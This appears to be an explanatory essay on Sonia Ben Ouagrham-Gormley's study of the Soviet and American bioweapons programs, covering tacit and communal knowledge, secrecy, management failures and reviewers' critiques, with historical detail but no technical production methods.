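# Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's case studies of the Soviet and American bioweapons programs

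## The two programs and how Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied them

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or toxins (poisons that living things produce) to harm people, animals or crops. The Soviet Union and the United States ran the two largest known programs to develop them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation at George Mason University, has used both as case studies to explain why such weapons are hard to make. She argues that gathering the right information and expertise does not guarantee a weapon, because a program also depends on how people organize, manage and share their work. She first made this argument in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), an article in the journal *International Security*, and developed it in a book, *Barriers to Bioweapons: The Challenges of Expertise and Organization for Weapons Development* (2014).

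The book starts from the puzzle of why the Soviet and American bioweapons programs did not achieve more. Many analysts and policymakers believed that anyone with biological material, scientific information and suitable equipment could produce a bioweapon. Ordinary laboratories and drug companies use all three, so none is especially hard to get, and if nothing else were needed, two rich states should have done very well. By the book's figures, the Soviet program ran for about 60 years and cost an estimated $35 billion. Soviet scientists did load several long-known disease agents into bombs, but their work on genetically engineered agents, the program's main work in its last two decades, never got past an exploratory phase. The American program ran for about 27 years and cost about $700 million. It left a small arsenal of bombs, half a dozen agents to fill them, and no missiles to carry them.

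The two spending totals can't be compared reliably. The Soviet total is nominally fifty times the American one, but the Americans were spending the dollars of the 1940s, 1950s and 1960s, and a dollar in 1955 bought roughly what five dollars bought in 1990. If the Soviet estimate is in late Cold War prices, the ratio falls to something like ten to one. Even that assumes a sensible way to convert Soviet spending into dollars, when planners in Moscow fixed prices and wages by decree and hid much of the budget. The American numbers are rough as well, and the appendix that lists them is titled "Approximate Budget Figures". Both governments spent heavily for a long time, but the totals aren't enough to determine which got better value.

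American officials began feasibility studies in 1941. But according to Nolan's (2016) review, *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*, the book dates the start of real offensive work to the autumn of 1943, when builders finished the first research buildings at Fort Detrick in Maryland. President Richard Nixon ended the program in 1969.

The Soviet program began earlier and ended much later than the American one. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025) traces it to a secret decree of 1928, after which the Red Army opened military institutes for biological research. A second decree, in 1971, launched what Smithson calls the modern program. In 1972 the Soviet Union became one of the first parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a nominally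 civilian organization that hid much of the weapons work. The treaty took effect in 1975, but the Soviet and then Russian program continued in secret until 1992, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *The Anthrax Diaries, A Documentary, Examines Secret Bioweapons Programs* (2015).

This chronology makes the two programs hard to compare. The American program closed before the treaty existed. Its details were classified, but the government never had to hide its existence. The Soviet program's very existence was secret for its last two decades. Differences in how freely the two programs' scientists could talk may therefore come partly from the treaty and partly from the Soviet system, and these two cases alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

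### The interviews

Outsiders knew very little about the Soviet program for most of its existence. In *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015), a review for the Arms Control Association, Kavita Berger noted that the first Soviet bioweapons scientist defected only in 1989 and that much of what historians now know about either program emerged after 1991. To learn how people in these laboratories worked together, researchers have to ask them.

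Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and technology who has written her own book on assessing bioweapons threats, carried out an oral history between 2008 and 2012, interviewing people in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan. They sought people from every part of both programs. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley lists technicians, biologists, specialists in production and testing, managers and administrative staff. This range matters because a laboratory scientist may not know why a production plant struggled, and a director may know nothing about the work in the laboratory. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also drew on declassified and unpublished archival material and two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan.

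This testimony has weaknesses. The Americans were recalling a program that had closed about forty years earlier. The Russians were discussing work that broke a treaty, and may not have felt free to say everything. People who spent their careers in a disappointing program may also find it easier to blame its managers than themselves. The Soviet accounts, at least, can be compared with separate testimony collected by Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred Soviet bioweapons scientists and visited 16 of their facilities.

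In one interview, which she described on the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a Russian scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said that of course they could, and that it would be easy. She then asked him to talk her through the whole job. At each step he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, or another kind of specialist they would need, and by the end he had decided that it wasn't so simple. Former American bioweaponeers changed their minds in the same way. She plainly had a direction in view and may have led him with her questions, but he supplied the obstacles himself. The story also suggests that experts might sincerely tell a government such weapons are easy to make because they no longer notice what they know.

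### Explicit, tacit and communal knowledge

She explains that blind spot by distinguishing explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and send, such as protocols, designs and published papers. Tacit knowledge is skill that comes from practice, is hard or impossible to put into words, and passes mainly between people who work together. Nolan uses the standard comparison with riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a manual.

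A better example, because both sides were experts, comes from the sociologist Harry Collins's paper "Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire" (2001). The Q, or quality factor, of a crystal measures how slowly a vibration in it dies away. Physicists measure the Q of sapphire by hanging the crystal from a greased thread. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported values so high that Western colleagues suspected them of making the numbers up. As Ben Ouagrham-Gormley retells it to Hear This Idea, Western physicists learned how the Soviets had got their results only after the Soviet collapse, when a Russian physicist visited a British laboratory and demonstrated the method. The British had been greasing the thread with animal fat. The visitor ran it behind his ear or under his nose to pick up oil from his skin. Some people's skin was too dry for this and some too oily. Even after the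 demonstration, the British needed about a year of practice to match the Soviet results.

The story contains more than one kind of tacit knowledge. Anyone could have published the instruction to use skin oil, but nobody saw that it mattered until a visit. The British had to learn by practice how much oil to use, and whose. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley takes from Collins this distinction between tacit knowledge that could be made explicit once direct contact reveals it and tacit knowledge that can't, which takes a long collaboration to learn. She also makes a point about trust. The British kept trying for a year because they had seen the result themselves. Otherwise, they might well have given up and gone on thinking that the Soviets had lied.

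Tacit knowledge also fades when people stop using it. In a roundtable of reviews by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), Alex Spelling cites one of the book's examples, a foam material for the warheads of American Trident missiles. When the government tried to make the foam again in the early 2000s, many of the specialists had retired, and the attempt ran into problems and extra costs.

The remaining kind, communal knowledge, is spread across a team, and no member holds all of it. Nobody at an aircraft manufacturer could build an airliner alone, and an outsider could not build one from documents, because part of the necessary knowledge lies in how the company's departments work together. A bioweapons program similarly needs biologists, engineers and many others, and hiring one of them provides only a fraction of the team's ability.

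This last idea changed her mind about a Western policy. After the Soviet Union broke up, Western governments paid former bioweapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they wouldn't sell their services to Iran or North Korea. She tells Hear This Idea that in the early 2000s her instinct was also to keep them there. She then studied how particular institutes had worked and concluded that the policy did little harm where knowledge was mostly personal, but that where it was mostly communal, paying the same team to keep working with the same agents preserved the knowledge the policy was meant to let fade.

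### Internal and outside factors

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reasons that if people and teams hold the important knowledge, then whatever affects how they work together affects the weapon. Her framework divides these influences into internal and outside factors. The internal factors, which she calls "endogenous variables," are the program's structure, the organization of work, the style of management and the social climate. The outside factors, or "exogenous variables," are political priority and interference, economic conditions, location and foreign help.

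Internal factors determine whether knowledge moves at all. People pick up tacit skills by working near each other for a long time, by moving between teams, and by admitting mistakes to a manager who won't punish them for it. Compartmentalization, which restricts each person or institute to the information their own task requires, limits all of this. External factors mostly determine whether the work is stable enough for knowledge to build up. If a leader loses interest or the budget collapses, a team can break up before it has learned enough. Failed handovers between Soviet institutes are an example of knowledge not moving, and repeated American reorganizations are an example of instability, though each program had some of both problems. Foreign help is also a factor, but it does little good unless the program's staff already know enough to absorb it.

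The framework supports her main claim, that the hardest barrier to making bioweapons comes after a program has its materials. With nuclear weapons the hardest barrier comes early, because a state needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, specialized plants that are difficult to acquire and hide. She thinks governments applied this model to biology, saw no comparable obstacle at the start, and concluded that no obstacle existed. In her account, living organisms change and react to small differences in handling and surroundings, so new problems arise at every stage of the work. Scaling up from a laboratory sample to larger quantities is notoriously difficult, in the drug industry as well as in weapons programs. Skill with one organism transfers poorly to another. Former American bioweaponeers told her that it took them about two decades to feel they knew their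 agents well enough to use them as weapons. She thinks new tools don't remove the difficulty, and George Mason University (2024), summarizing her argument, extends this to AI on the grounds that each new tool requires new expertise.

The Soviet and American cases show that a state can have materials, money and good scientists and still make slow progress. They are weaker evidence of how easily a small group could get the materials, since a superpower can buy or build things that others can't.

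### What counts as success

Her argument depends on what counts as a poor result. In the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, the political scientist Jacques Hymans complained that she never clearly says in the book when a state or group has succeeded in producing a bioweapon. The treaty doesn't help much, because it bans agents only in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Hymans wanted a rough test, like the first nuclear explosion that scholars use to date a country's entry into the nuclear club.

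Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the book defined a working weapon in a footnote to the first chapter, and conceded that the definition belonged in the main text. A working weapon is "one that when delivered can produce mass casualty effects", as opposed to local contamination. An agent qualifies only if it comes with a means of delivery that works and doesn't destroy it. By this test, she wrote, the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, while the book's three smaller cases, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, did not.

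By that definition, if both superpowers had working weapons, neither program simply failed, and the question becomes why they achieved so little beyond that. She therefore measures the American program against what the country's armed forces wanted, and the Soviet program against the engineered weapons it set out to build in the 1970s. Both tests are fair, but they are different, and a program with modest aims will look better on such a test than an ambitious one. The choice of test also matters for South Africa. Hymans points out that its program made the assassination weapons it was told to make, so it succeeded by its own goals but failed by her definition. Spelling, a historian, likewise thought that a different method might challenge the book's picture of limited gains.

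Her strongest comparison is also in the reply to her reviewers. She says that by the 1960s the Soviet program had achieved about as much as the American one, despite starting twenty years earlier. This compares the programs at a single date, before the treaty drove either of them underground, and doesn't rely on their budgets or ambitions.

Hymans raised a more worrying objection about the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk, which killed more than sixty people. He argued that the leak might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown toward the city center, yet the book doesn't treat that anthrax as a weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that the leak was an accident and that the agent was still under development. Both points are correct, but they don't fully answer his objection. A definition based on finished weapons is a reasonable way to judge a weapons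 program, but it is a less reliable guide to danger because a program can threaten many people before it has anything an army would accept.

Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist in the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, made a more modest request for a table rating all the cases on each factor, so that readers could begin to see which conditions success requires. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley called it a good suggestion, but thought a table might oversimplify the complicated ways the factors interact. She has a point, since many different explanations could fit five cases and eight or so factors. But a table would also have made her commit to a rating for each program, and readers could then have checked whether she applied the same standard to the Soviet and American programs. Smithson later showed that such a comparison is possible, at least in part, by contrasting the Soviet and Iraqi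 programs under a common list of headings that included motivation, organization, level of science and military doctrine.

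## The Soviet program: secrecy, separated institutes and political control

### The institutes and their cover

The Soviet program began inside the Red Army. In the mid-1920s Yakov Fishman, who ran the army's chemical weapons agency, set up a small laboratory in Moscow to test whether biological warfare was feasible, and his report on its work led to the secret decree of 1928. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes the main military institute's repeated moves after that. In 1937 its deputy director caught plague during an experiment, traveled to Moscow before he had symptoms, and infected two other people. All three died, and the Kremlin moved the institute to an island in a lake. The authorities moved it to Saratov after Germany invaded in 1941, and then to Kirov during the Battle of Stalingrad. After the war the Ministry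 of Defense added a virus institute at Zagorsk, near Moscow, and another institute at Sverdlovsk in the Urals, which remained a branch of Kirov until 1960.

In the 1970s the government built a much larger network, Biopreparat, beside these institutes. It formally belonged to the civilian agency for the microbiological industry, but according to *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*, the Ministry of Defense paid for it and its head was a lieutenant general. Its leading sites included two near Moscow, one in Leningrad, the virology institute Vector near Novosibirsk in Siberia, and a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Leningrad and Novosibirsk are about 3,000 kilometers apart.

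Smithson estimates that the whole program had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 people. Roughly 30,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, 15,000 for the Ministry of Defense and 10,000 for the Ministry of Agriculture, which studied diseases of crops and livestock. The Ministry of Health and the Academy of Sciences also had institutes in the program. A directorate in the Ministry of Defense was responsible for coordinating Biopreparat with the military institutes, but authority was divided even within a single Soviet republic. The *Kazakhstan Biological Overview*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists four main weapons sites in Kazakhstan, which reported to different authorities in Moscow.

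The program's planners limited contact between institutes, and between laboratories inside them, so that few people would know about the whole program. Smithson describes four levels of access. At the first, new recruits mostly thought they had taken ordinary research jobs, and found it odd that they weren't allowed to talk to scientists in neighboring laboratories. At the second, officials told them that their work was for defense against an American program. At the third, they learned that it was offensive, and at the fourth, they heard about particular weapons and some of the connections between them. Few scientists knew everything that went on in their own institute.

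### What hiding the program cost

After 1972 the Soviet government had to hide its bioweapons program because it had promised not to have one. Many Biopreparat plants made veterinary and pharmaceutical products as a front. Ministries set up separate offices to keep the weapons work away from their other business, the KGB guarded the sites and spied on the staff, and the Ministry of Justice kept special courts for the program's legal affairs. In the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, Philip Egert, a scholar of science and technology, quotes Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's judgment that covertness "dramatically raises the financial cost" of such a program and harms its science. The extra cost is hard to isolate, because a plant that made animal medicines as cover could also sell them.

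Secrecy also harms the science. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that a scientist stuck on a problem in a covert program may not know of a colleague elsewhere who has already solved it. She added that managers of covert programs tend to appoint people they trust over people who know the subject. That seems to fit the Soviet program less well than the Iraqi one, since Smithson says the modern Soviet program recruited its scientists from the country's best universities.

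The military institutes had worked in secret for more than forty years before the treaty, so it did not cause all of this secrecy. Some information also got through. According to Zilinskas, Biopreparat's scientists learned some of the program's plans from military colleagues while working or relaxing together. People can share plans in conversation, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that they need months of working side by side to pass on laboratory skill.

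### Handing over a weapon

The transfer of an anthrax weapon from the military institute at Kirov to the Biopreparat plant at Stepnogorsk, roughly 1,500 kilometers away, is the clearest example of the effects of separation. Kirov's scientists had designed the weapon, and the plant's staff had to work out how to produce it. As Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts on Hear This Idea, the plant's staff received about 400 pages of documents and a sample of the agent, tried for two years, and failed. They then asked the designers to come and work with them. Even with the designers there, they needed three more years and ended up with a different weapon from the one they had set out to make.

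Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's theory of tacit knowledge predicts the two years of failure before the designers arrived. The next three years are more surprising, because the designers should have settled the matter fairly quickly if they had brought all the missing knowledge with them. She explains that the plant had different equipment, staff and surroundings, so the visitors and their hosts had to develop a new process, which gave them a new product. Some of the designers' knowledge was therefore specific to the work at Kirov.

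Much of the early delay came from how the program was organized. Drug companies usually bring production engineers into a project while the laboratory is still developing the product. The Soviet program kept designers and producers apart. Managers sent the designers only after the documents had failed and two years had passed, though nothing about anthrax required the wait.

A smallpox weapon also took four years to pass from one institute to another for production. Smallpox is a virus and anthrax a bacterium, so the similar delays suggest that the handover caused the trouble, rather than a peculiarity of one organism. But nobody knows how long either weapon's designers would have needed to reach production at their own institutes. Scale-up is slow in the drug industry too, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told her reviewers that power shortages were common in the Soviet Union, so some of the delay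 would probably have occurred even without a handover.

According to *Joint Stock Company "Biomedpreparat-Engineering Center"*, NTI's profile of the Stepnogorsk plant, the anthrax work instead came from Sverdlovsk after the 1979 leak, and core specialists and equipment followed between 1984 and 1987. Both accounts may be partly right, because Kirov and Sverdlovsk had once been a single organization. NTI also reports that by 1988 the plant had developed the deadliest anthrax agent in the Soviet arsenal, although full production never took place. If so, the altered product was not a failure, even though the handover was slow and wasteful.

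Kathleen Vogel, who carried out the oral history with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, also studied a former production plant in Kazakhstan. In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, she concludes that money, recipes and equipment don't produce a militarily useful weapon without the accumulated experience of the people who made it. The two scholars share a theory and many of their interviews, so Vogel's agreement is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be.

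Vector had difficulty turning civilian scientists into weapons scientists. The institute opened in the 1970s with leading virologists from the university in Novosibirsk, under a director known for work on smallpox. None of them had worked on weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says they spent their first five years on experiments meant only to teach them the agents, safety conditions and techniques of weapons work. Trainers from an older weapons institute helped them throughout, and she thinks they would have needed much longer without that help.

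During those five years the staff were also getting a new institute running, so the period doesn't show how long a virologist needs to learn the work. The case does show that ordinary expertise was not enough. It also shows that the program's managers could lend people from one institute to another when they chose to, so the two wasted years at Stepnogorsk look more like bad management than an unavoidable result of secrecy.

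### Whether Sverdlovsk had a weapon

The dispute between Hymans and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley over the 1979 leak depends partly on this history. Smithson attributes the accident to a ventilation filter that nobody had replaced. Officials covered it up by telling local doctors that the victims had eaten contaminated meat. Hymans thought the anthrax should count as a weapon. In the roundtable, he argued more broadly from both superpower cases that a weapon that can kill large numbers of people is easier to make than one an army would want, because an army also needs accurate targeting, quick and predictable effects, and protection for its own troops. He noted that the book dates large-scale testing of "the anthrax weapon" to the late 1980s, years after the leak had nearly caused a catastrophe.

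Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who replied that the agent was still under development, dated the completion of its production process to the early 1980s, at Stepnogorsk.

Zilinskas's account casts doubt on hers. He says the Sverdlovsk institute's main function was to mass-produce pathogens for weapons, and he lists anthrax among the agents that the Soviets had turned into weapons before 1972. They may have had an older anthrax weapon and been developing a better one. If so, she could be right about the agent that leaked, but the country would still have had an anthrax weapon in 1979. The early-1980s completion date in her reply is also doubtful. According to NTI, specialists were still moving to Stepnogorsk in 1987, which better fits the late-1980s testing described in her book.

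### Purges, Lysenko and faked results

Political leaders had damaged the program long before the Soviet Union had a treaty violation to hide. Fishman, the program's founder, fell victim to Stalin's purges in 1937. The secret police arrested many other microbiologists and put some of them to work as prisoners in closed laboratories. One of these prisoners, a specialist in the bacterial disease tularemia, had to develop a vaccine against it. Some prisoners chose to stay at the same institutes after their release. Zilinskas presumes that enough scientists survived to keep the program going. But if skill resides in people and teams, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues, the survivors could not have learned everything their dead colleagues knew from written records.

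Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, did longer-lasting damage. He used doctored data to convince Stalin that his methods would multiply crop yields. With the backing of Stalin and then Nikita Khrushchev, he kept standard genetics out of Soviet biology until 1964. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told her reviewers that the Stalin and Lysenko years removed a large number of competent scientists. When the leadership decided in the early 1970s to build a weapons program on molecular biology, most Soviet microbiologists still didn't understand the field, according to Zilinskas.

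Later interference was less deadly but more routine. The KGB, the Communist Party and the trade unions had representatives in every facility, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says they meddled in scientific questions. The unions did not protect scientists in trouble, because they represented the state rather than the workers. Spelling, summarizing the book's Soviet chapter, mentions arrests, sackings and "sometimes worse".

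People in this position learned to follow the approved procedure and, if it didn't work, to report that it had. Falsification was common, according to the book, as it was throughout the Soviet economy. Smithson describes workers who faced impossible five-year targets and faked their production records. The damage spreads further in a laboratory because other scientists plan their work around false results, and in a compartmentalized program few of them can check those results.

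### How far the engineered weapons got

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley judges the program's work on genetic engineering most harshly. This work was the program's main purpose after the early 1970s, but she holds that it stayed exploratory. In her reply to the reviewers, she asked why two decades of expansion had produced no weapon based on an engineered agent.

Smithson gives the program more credit. In her account, Soviet scientists created many altered strains, tested at least one of them on animals, and turned antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax into weapons. She agrees that they never put the most ambitious agents into production, including chimeras, which combine genetic material from different organisms. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists summary of the fullest history of the program, by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, says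 Soviet scientists spent years trying to create a viral chimera. Smithson and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore disagree mainly about familiar germs with added traits. If Smithson is right, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's word "exploratory" seems to understate how far that work got.

Much of the evidence for these achievements comes from scientists who left. The best known is Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy director. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he describes leaving for the United States in 1992 after seventeen years in the organization and giving American officials their first comprehensive picture of it. Smithson reports that the CIA and the Pentagon thought he exaggerated how much agent the Soviet Union could make, though visitors to the production sites later found astonishing capacity. That doesn't settle what the altered strains could do, because the dispute was about quantities. The faked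 results are another reason for caution, since a senior official could repeat in good faith successes that the program's scientists had invented.

The accounts also differ on why the work was never finished. Smithson points to the collapse of the Soviet economy in 1991, which cut off funding, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that money wasn't the main obstacle. The program's history favors her view. Its supervisors approved a plan for engineered pathogens in 1975, and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a five-year plan worth a billion dollars as late as 1987. The work was still unfinished after sixteen years of such support, though we can't know what another five years would have produced.

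In the roundtable, Montgomery wrote that the Soviet program had so many problems that he wondered how it ever produced anything useful. He therefore thought it a poor test of whether genetic engineering can yield new weapons. A better-run program might have got further with the same science.

### How the program achieved anything

Hymans pursued the same question further. The book calls the Soviet structure "the complete opposite of what is required to use knowledge efficiently", yet the Soviets did make weapons. It attributes this to the country's long tradition of research in the relevant sciences, which gave the program a head start and made new knowledge easier to absorb. Hymans found this plausible but incomplete, because it doesn't explain how such a badly managed program made use of that tradition.

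He suggested that the fragmentation she treats as a barrier may also have partly protected Soviet scientists from political control. Perhaps the program was so large and fragmented that Moscow couldn't control all of it, which gave its scientists more freedom, and they did better than Iraq's as a result. Iraq had also started with reasonably good scientists, but the regime soon replaced them with party loyalists. Its program was small, so its scientists couldn't escape Saddam Hussein's control.

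Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejected the idea that Soviet scientists were autonomous, writing that the KGB and the Party were in every facility. She credited the program's successes to certain facility directors and political figures who overcame its defects and built on the country's existing know-how. Fragmentation then kept their advances from spreading to other institutes, so the program wasted enormous resources. She also cited South Africa, where the director of the weapons program had complete freedom from political and military authorities and used it to enrich himself.

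The South African case shows that freedom isn't enough, which doesn't refute Hymans, since he needed to show only that it helped. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley comes close to conceding that it does when she credits able directors with overcoming a bad system, because they could do so only with some room to act. Zilinskas gives an example from outside the weapons program. During the Lysenko years, directors of Soviet chemistry and physics institutes hired geneticists under false pretenses and let them go on working. One of the country's leading centers for genetics grew out of an institute for atomic energy. These separate institutes sheltered good scientists, though from Lysenko and not from the managers of a weapons program. Fragmentation could easily protect a good laboratory and also stop everyone else from learning from it.

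She also asked Hymans to explain why a twenty-year head start over the Americans had disappeared by the 1960s. The lead was nearer fifteen years, judging by the dates of the Soviet decree and the first American offensive work, and the war took up part of that time. Zilinskas thinks Soviet scientists worked more on vaccines and other defenses against natural disease than on weapons during the war. By the late 1960s, he writes, the program was making little progress, and one of its scientists, Igor Domaradskij, later claimed that the military had considered shutting it down. Zilinskas gives two probable reasons, that senior officers had come to think nuclear weapons mattered far more and that Lysenko had crippled Soviet biology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's framework can include both as outside factors. But neither has much to do with fragmentation, and Biopreparat's scattered network didn't exist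 until the 1970s, after the lead had gone.

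## The American program: divided management, low priority and interrupted work

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses the American bioweapons program as a contrast to the Soviet one because its scientists faced no figure like Lysenko, no secret police in their laboratories and no treaty that forced them to hide their work. The program offered many of the working conditions that her theory recommends, but it still disappointed the armed forces. Her chapter on it is subtitled "scientific progress, operational failure". She attributes much of the trouble to the people above the laboratories who decided the program's purpose and whether its projects would continue.

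### The wartime start

Before the war, most American officers thought germs would make impractical weapons. In a history of Fort Detrick, William Vogel (2021), in *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War*, cites a 1933 article by Leon Fox, an Army medical officer who thought modern medicine could easily defeat such weapons. (William Vogel is a different scholar from Kathleen Vogel, who worked on the oral history.)

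Much of the early push came from scientists. In the fall of 1941, members of the National Academy of Sciences began working secretly with the military to find out whether germs could be practical weapons. In December 1942 they invited Ira Baldwin, a soil microbiologist at the University of Wisconsin, to a meeting about whether anyone could grow dangerous microbes in bulk. Many of those present doubted it. Baldwin, who had worked with harmless microbes on a large scale, said it could be done, and within weeks he was organizing a team. Despite his confidence, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that scale-up repeatedly caused delays and failures in both the Soviet and American programs.

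Baldwin chose a quiet National Guard airfield outside Frederick, Maryland, which became Camp Detrick and later Fort Detrick. He had expected a small staff, but it grew into the hundreds in 1943 and the thousands by the end of the war, as the government moved university projects to the site. The program began under the War Research Service, a civilian agency led by the drug company executive George Merck, but the Army's Chemical Warfare Service had taken it over by 1944. A full-scale production plant was ready but had not started operating when Japan surrendered in 1945.

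On the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that the Americans started with no bioweapons expertise. They had no experience of their own, but according to William Vogel, the British and Canadians had been running programs since the late 1930s and shared information with their new allies.

### Working conditions at Detrick

The program recruited scientists from universities such as MIT, Harvard and Cornell. According to Spelling's summary of the book, work went best where scientists, technicians and managers shared a site, exchanged ideas freely and socialized together. The Americans also did some systems planning, which means managing the parts of a project together rather than separately. In her review for the Arms Control Association, Berger adds that Detrick's scientists could talk to colleagues at other military institutions, universities and private companies, and in allied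 countries. The Soviet staff at Stepnogorsk, by contrast, struggled with documents for two years before they worked with the weapon's designers.

Detrick was still a secret laboratory. Its scientists needed permission to publish, and some lobbied to loosen the rules. William Vogel finds that they kept much closer ties to ordinary journals and conferences than physicists in the nuclear weapons laboratories did. But after a report of a few pages shortly after the war, officials said so little in public that he calls the program's existence "a kind of open secret". Nolan's review, *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*, notes that heavy classification in the program's early years had caused problems like those the Soviets later faced. The American program was therefore open only in comparison with the Soviet one, and less so in its early years.

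### Two decades of learning

Even with these advantages, the veterans Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed said the learning took about two decades. Counting from autumn 1943, it would have lasted until about 1963, six years before the program ended.

The figure probably describes the program as a whole rather than how long one person took to learn the job. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley did her interviews between 2008 and 2012, when anyone who had been a working scientist in 1943 would have been around ninety. Anyone who joined after 1950 had less than two decades in the program before it closed, so many of the veterans were probably including years they knew about only from older colleagues.

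The two decades also include the program's interruptions. A team that keeps losing people and funding will learn slowly even if the subject is fairly easy. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley contrasts the American figure with Vector's five years, but the two figures measure different things. Vector's virologists were learning the techniques of weapons work, while the Americans were judging when they understood particular agents well enough to use them. The American estimate is good evidence that talented scientists with ample equipment could not master the work quickly, but much weaker evidence of how long a steadier program would need.

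### Nobody in charge of the whole program

In her introduction to the roundtable, the historical sociologist Lynn Eden summarizes what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says went wrong with the American program. It lacked unified management, its parts were badly coordinated, the government reorganized it several times, and it generally had low priority. Eden calls the result "anemic".

According to the book, about a dozen agencies took part in decisions about the program and disagreed about its goals. Spelling mentions rivalries between the armed services, between professions, and between individuals and institutions that should have collaborated.

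These divisions matter because a weapon has to satisfy several groups at once. Researchers may produce an agent that works in the laboratory but that engineers can't make reliably, or engineers may solve that problem for a weapon that no service plans to use. Someone has to tell each group what the others need while it can still change course. A reorganization can disrupt this communication even if every scientist stays in the same laboratory with the same colleagues.

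This explains how the program could have had good working conditions and bad coordination at the same time. People at Detrick could walk down the hall to ask a colleague a question, but they didn't have such easy access to the generals and officials who set their goals and budgets. Berger reports that military and political leaders argued about what role bioweapons should play in war, and that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes some of these arguments to poor communication between scientists and policymakers.

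### The missing manager

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the program needed a "heterogeneous engineer", which her book defines as someone who "manages and sustains the alliances" that support a long technological project. Montgomery credits the term to Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's example is General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project. Groves dealt with the project's backers in Washington, while Robert Oppenheimer managed the scientists at Los Alamos.

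In her reply to the reviewers, she explains that such a manager keeps political and military leaders informed about progress and about what the scientists can and can't do. She says that leaders who approve a program don't automatically keep funding it, and that even the Manhattan Project had to justify itself and compete for money and materials. Because the American bioweapons program had no such manager, its political and financial support stayed weak, and the result was "stop-and-go projects".

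The lack of such a manager plausibly explains the program's low priority, but the two are difficult to separate. Groves was promoting a weapon that the president already wanted urgently. An equally talented bioweapons manager might have spent years lobbying officials who didn't want the weapons. The program did have effective advocates at the start, since Baldwin and Merck helped build a large organization within about two years, despite the military's earlier doubts. After the war, it may have lacked a convincing argument for bioweapons as much as it lacked someone to make it.

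The Soviet comparison doesn't settle this. Berger reads the book as saying that American facilities often lacked heterogeneous engineers, while Soviet ones had them. But she describes their job differently, as combining basic and applied research to turn discoveries into weapons. That is closer to coordinating work inside a program than to defending its budget. If Soviet facilities did have such managers, they weren't enough to produce the engineered weapons the program wanted.

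### Interruptions and lost skills

Interrupting a project can delay it by more than the length of the pause. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that skills fade without practice and that a team whose members have scattered must relearn how to work together. Scientists also adjust their procedures as they go, often without recording the changes, so a new team may not be able to continue the work from the old team's files alone.

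There is good evidence that the American program was disrupted. William Vogel records that most of Detrick's wartime researchers returned to civilian life, while a minority stayed on and worked with new recruits. Egert, drawing on the book, reports long delays, repeated failures and extra costs when either superpower tried to move bioweapons work between sites and teams.

Much of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation for why such disruption does damage comes from research on other organizations. Studies of companies have found that mistakes and production problems often follow when experienced employees leave, as happened with the Trident foam. It is reasonable to infer that Detrick lost skills in the same way after 1945, but the departures alone don't show which skills it lost or how long the new staff took to recover them.

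Baldwin went back to Wisconsin but continued to advise the military, and civilian microbiologists came to Detrick to learn new techniques. These contacts probably limited the loss of knowledge, though occasional advice is a poor substitute for working together every day.

In the roundtable, Montgomery suggested that an organization might be good at creating knowledge but bad at passing it to the next generation, and that the book doesn't clearly separate the two. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said the question needed more thought. The distinction matters for Detrick, where close quarters and informal talk could have helped each group of scientists learn while turnover kept the program from retaining what they knew.

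### An arsenal the military didn't want

By the late 1960s the United States had a small arsenal and, in Egert's words, a "complete bioweapons research, production, and testing capability". Its scientists had tested several types of bomb, which met Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's definition of a working weapon, but the military was still dissatisfied. According to Egert, after nearly three decades the program had not produced a weapon that fitted the military's needs or its doctrine (its plans for how to fight).

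A comparison with other countries supports Spelling's point that the judgment of limited gains depends on the method used to reach it. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count only about two dozen countries with organized bioweapons programs since 1900. Most of those programs had fewer than 100 people and never had effective weapons. Only the Soviet Union and the United States are known to have developed the ability to spread agents on a large scale. By this standard, the American program was one of the two most successful of these programs.

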